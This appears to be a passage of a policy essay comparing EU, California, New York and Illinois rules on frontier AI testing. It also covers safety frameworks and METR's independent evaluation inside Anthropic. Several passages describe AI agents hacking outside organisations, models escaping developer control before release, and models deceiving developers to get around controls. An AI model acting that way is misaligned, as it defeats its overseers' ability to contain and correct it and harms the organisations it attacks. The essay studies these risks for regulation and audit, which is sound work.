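The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 and asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). The requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright (Euractiv, *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

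The EU AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations over the summer. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews story, reports that the office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, who leads the Commission's technology policy, said the requests covered security, monitoring and "external evaluation".

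These incidents also exposed a possible gap in the Act. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether the Act applies to a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it. 虎嗅网's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Signatories to the code agree to assess risks throughout development, but the Commission's power to fine them comes from the Act. The gap is serious for loss of control because a model can escape before anyone decides to release it.

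### California's definition of catastrophe

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text. Under the law, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

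- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight, or do something else unsupervised that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

This is narrower than the EU's list. It leaves out harm that builds up over many conversations, because that is not a single incident. If someone gets attack code from the airline's chat window and personally directs an attack on a hospital, the model has arguably not acted without human oversight, even if many people die. The EU code covers both models that help people carry out large-scale attacks and models that attack on their own.

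SB 53's main duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a frontier safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks, choose safeguards, use outside evaluators and manage risks from using their models internally. With each new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, the results and the extent of any outside involvement.

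The law does not specify a test or a pass mark. It also does not require outside evaluators, so a developer could apparently comply by saying that it used none.

| | EU code and AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Those with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10²⁵ operations | Those above 10²⁶ operations |
| Severe-risk tests | State-of-the-art evaluations of four named risks | Whatever the developer's framework sets out |
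| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Developer must disclose how far it used them |
| Who sees the results | AI Office gets a full report; the public may get a summary | The public gets a summary |
| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | $1 million per violation |

California's law clearly covers internal use. Large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. They would therefore have to address some dangers that arise before release, which EU law may not cover.

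The rules on reporting incidents are weaker. California requires a developer to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But most qualifying incidents involve death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around its controls and this materially increases catastrophic risk, unless it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. If an agent escaped and hacked another company without deceiving its developer or injuring anyone, the developer might not have to report it to California. The EU code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model.

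New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 resemble California's law but take effect only at the start of 2027, so they can't explain any tests that developers have published so far. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will be the first state to require large developers to have an independent audit every year, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

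### What changed after the duties began

Most leading developers were publishing tests for severe risks before any law required them. Twelve companies published frameworks after a 2024 summit in Seoul, and California's legislature acknowledged in SB 53 that this was already industry practice among major developers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were also publishing results from tests for dangerous capabilities, so those tests are not evidence that the laws worked.

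Any effect should be easier to see at companies that had paid less attention to loss of control. Meta is the best candidate, because it added loss of control to its framework and published test results for Muse Spark in April 2026, three months after SB 53 took effect. However, Muse Spark was capable enough that Meta had other reasons to run the tests. Microsoft also added loss of control to its framework but set no threshold, which looks more like a change to its documentation than to its testing.

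A proper study would compare developers that the laws cover with similar ones that they don't. If *C* is the average number of severe-risk tests that covered developers publish with each model, and *U* is the average for the others, the estimated effect is

(*C* after − *C* before) − (*U* after − *U* before).

Suppose covered developers went from six tests to ten, and the others from two to four. The estimated effect would be two tests, because covered developers would probably have added the other two anyway. Researchers could do the same calculation for bias tests, where a negative number would suggest that the laws had displaced some of them. The comparison would be rough because the two groups differ in size and ability. Reuel and colleagues' scores for developers' release reports stop in September 2025, too early to show an effect of SB 53.

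Published tests would also leave out whatever developers report only to regulators. Under the EU code, signatories must give the AI Office every evaluation result relevant to a model's systemic risks, and at least five randomly chosen examples from each relevant evaluation. The office will therefore be able to see whether testing has improved long before outsiders can. It could help them by publishing anonymised totals.

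### How much the frameworks promise

SB 53 holds developers to their own frameworks, so its effect depends on what they promise. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the 12 frameworks against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They supported each of the 780 scores with quotations and reasons.

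Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. An imaginary company that matched the best of the 12 companies on every criterion would score 54%, so a company at the median could triple its score by copying commitments that its competitors had already made.

| Area | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance, such as who makes decisions and who audits them | 20% | 75% |
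| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

No company scored high on analysing risks, which suggests that even the best don't yet know how to do it well. For governance, companies can borrow methods from older industries, yet seven of the 12 scored zero for involving internal auditors.

On loss of control, companies mostly described research they hoped to do rather than safeguards they would use. Most scored close to zero for commitments to look for unknown risks because they concentrated on familiar ones such as weapons and cyberattacks. All scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept.

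The scores measure written commitments, so a company that tests carefully but writes little would score badly. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a commitment existed rather than how good it was, and acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. Their criteria come from an earlier proposal that one of them co-wrote. A company might reasonably object that it can't match the nuclear industry's standards because methods for testing AI are so new. Still, the researchers did the scoring just before SB 53 took effect, so repeating it would show whether the law has led companies to promise more.

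### When a company writes its own standard

A company may pass a compliance review because it set itself an easy test. Suppose a developer's framework requires extra safeguards if a model completes more than half of 20 exercises in escaping from a sealed computer system. The model completes eight, and a reviewer confirms that the developer ran the test and applied the threshold correctly. If evaluators with better tools could have got the model to complete 16, the model has passed review without the safeguards it needed.

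SB 53 may even encourage vague promises, because a developer can be fined for breaking a commitment to pause when a model passes a stated score, but can hardly break a promise that it "may consider" pausing. Stelling and colleagues found that most companies already used this kind of language for important decisions, and they note that it is legally unclear what would count as violating a framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) warns that without strong third-party checks, the state may enforce the law only in egregious cases.

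Some commitments have become weaker. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and its commitments to outside audits, but urged the company to reverse its retreat from promises to pause. The index does not connect this retreat to SB 53, and competition could explain it just as well.

Letting companies write their own frameworks keeps the law from requiring a test that may soon be useless. New York City's bias audit shows how a precisely defined calculation can miss important failures. Tests for loss of control are changing much faster than tests for hiring bias, and many of the people who understand loss-of-control tests work for the developers.

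*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by 13 writers, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for future policy, with the state trusting companies to design their own risk management and then checking their claims. The writers think California still needs a stronger system for evaluating models, more information about serious incidents, and a plan for AI that fully automates AI research. Some of the writers have close ties to the people the report advises or discusses. Since working on it, one has joined Anthropic and another has joined the state office that receives companies' incident reports.

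The EU code addresses part of the objection. In the escape example, it would require evaluators to use state-of-the-art methods to bring out the model's ability, so the AI Office could challenge the result of eight. But signatories still choose their own thresholds, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and assess their own frameworks each year.

An outside reviewer could check three separate things:

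| What the reviewer checks | What this would find in the escape example |
|---|---|
| Whether the developer followed its framework | No problem |
| Whether the framework is strict enough | The threshold of half may be too high |
| Whether the test result is right | The model can complete 16 exercises, not eight |

A compliance review covers only the first check, but it is still worth doing because a developer under pressure to launch may skip a test it promised to run. Proposals for frontier AI audits would add the other two checks by giving auditors secure access to unpublished information. The most ambitious proposals would have auditors check a company continuously, using methods that work even if the company tries to deceive them. The value of Illinois's audits will depend on how many of the three checks the auditors make.

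### METR's work inside Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, so they could check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments. The following month, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that a team from METR had started work. The company also uses the evaluators SecureBio and Accenture. It says an evaluator should not own shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally.

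The METR team had six people, with company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

METR's earlier work for Anthropic, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied only on the company's own internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. But reviewers who see only a company's report can find weak arguments in it without learning what the company left out.

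On 5 November, METR published two assessments, based on much more access, of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. This matters because models could become more capable faster than people can learn to control them. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that its models as of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold by then.

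A company's own compliance check might miss this. Anthropic wrote the threshold, but outsiders with access to its data could still dispute how the company had applied it. The finding also shows that a model can cross a threshold while posing little risk. If a threshold is badly chosen, a model could also pose a great deal of risk while staying below it, so a reviewer needs to judge both whether the model crosses the threshold and how much risk it poses.

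METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows the limits of the arrangement. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR had the right to say when redactions affected its findings and to describe the missing evidence in general terms. Readers therefore know what kind of evidence is missing but have to trust METR's interpretation of it, and METR says much of it could be interpreted in more than one way.

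SE Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argued before the work began that METR had too few staff and was too close to the industry. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. An accountant with comparable ties might have to withdraw from an audit. METR did contradict Anthropic about the threshold, which is some evidence against this criticism, but it also agreed that the risk was low. Finding that Anthropic should delay a profitable release would be a harder test of METR's independence.

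SE Gyges also objects that Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave. The EU's AI Office has that kind of legal authority but not many staff. A law that gave approved evaluators a right of access would combine that authority with expert staff like METR's.

### Who the laws leave out

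The software company in the airline example doesn't train models, so SB 53 doesn't apply to it. The law probably still wouldn't apply if the company lightly retrained another developer's frontier model, because it appears to cover only companies that have used the required computing power themselves. The EU code's safety chapter covers models rather than the products companies build with them.

The code applies to these products indirectly. Model developers must consider the software around a model and test the model with the kinds of tools it is likely to have, such as an email account or a refund system. But the model developer won't know the airline's refund limit, and neither set of rules requires the software company to test whether its product stays within that limit.

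SB 53 also exempts smaller developers from its most important duties. A company with $400 million in revenue that trains a model using twice the law's computing threshold must report critical incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses. It doesn't need a framework or a summary of catastrophic risks. The legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But by Shavell's argument, these are among the companies that most need an outside incentive to test for disasters.

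These laws also don't cover everyday failures, such as a false report about one refund. The AI Act has separate rules for high-risk products, such as hiring software, but 高 reports that the EU has postponed the rules for standalone products until December 2027. Even then, a customer-service agent would probably not count as high-risk, so the airline itself will have to ask its supplier for the test.
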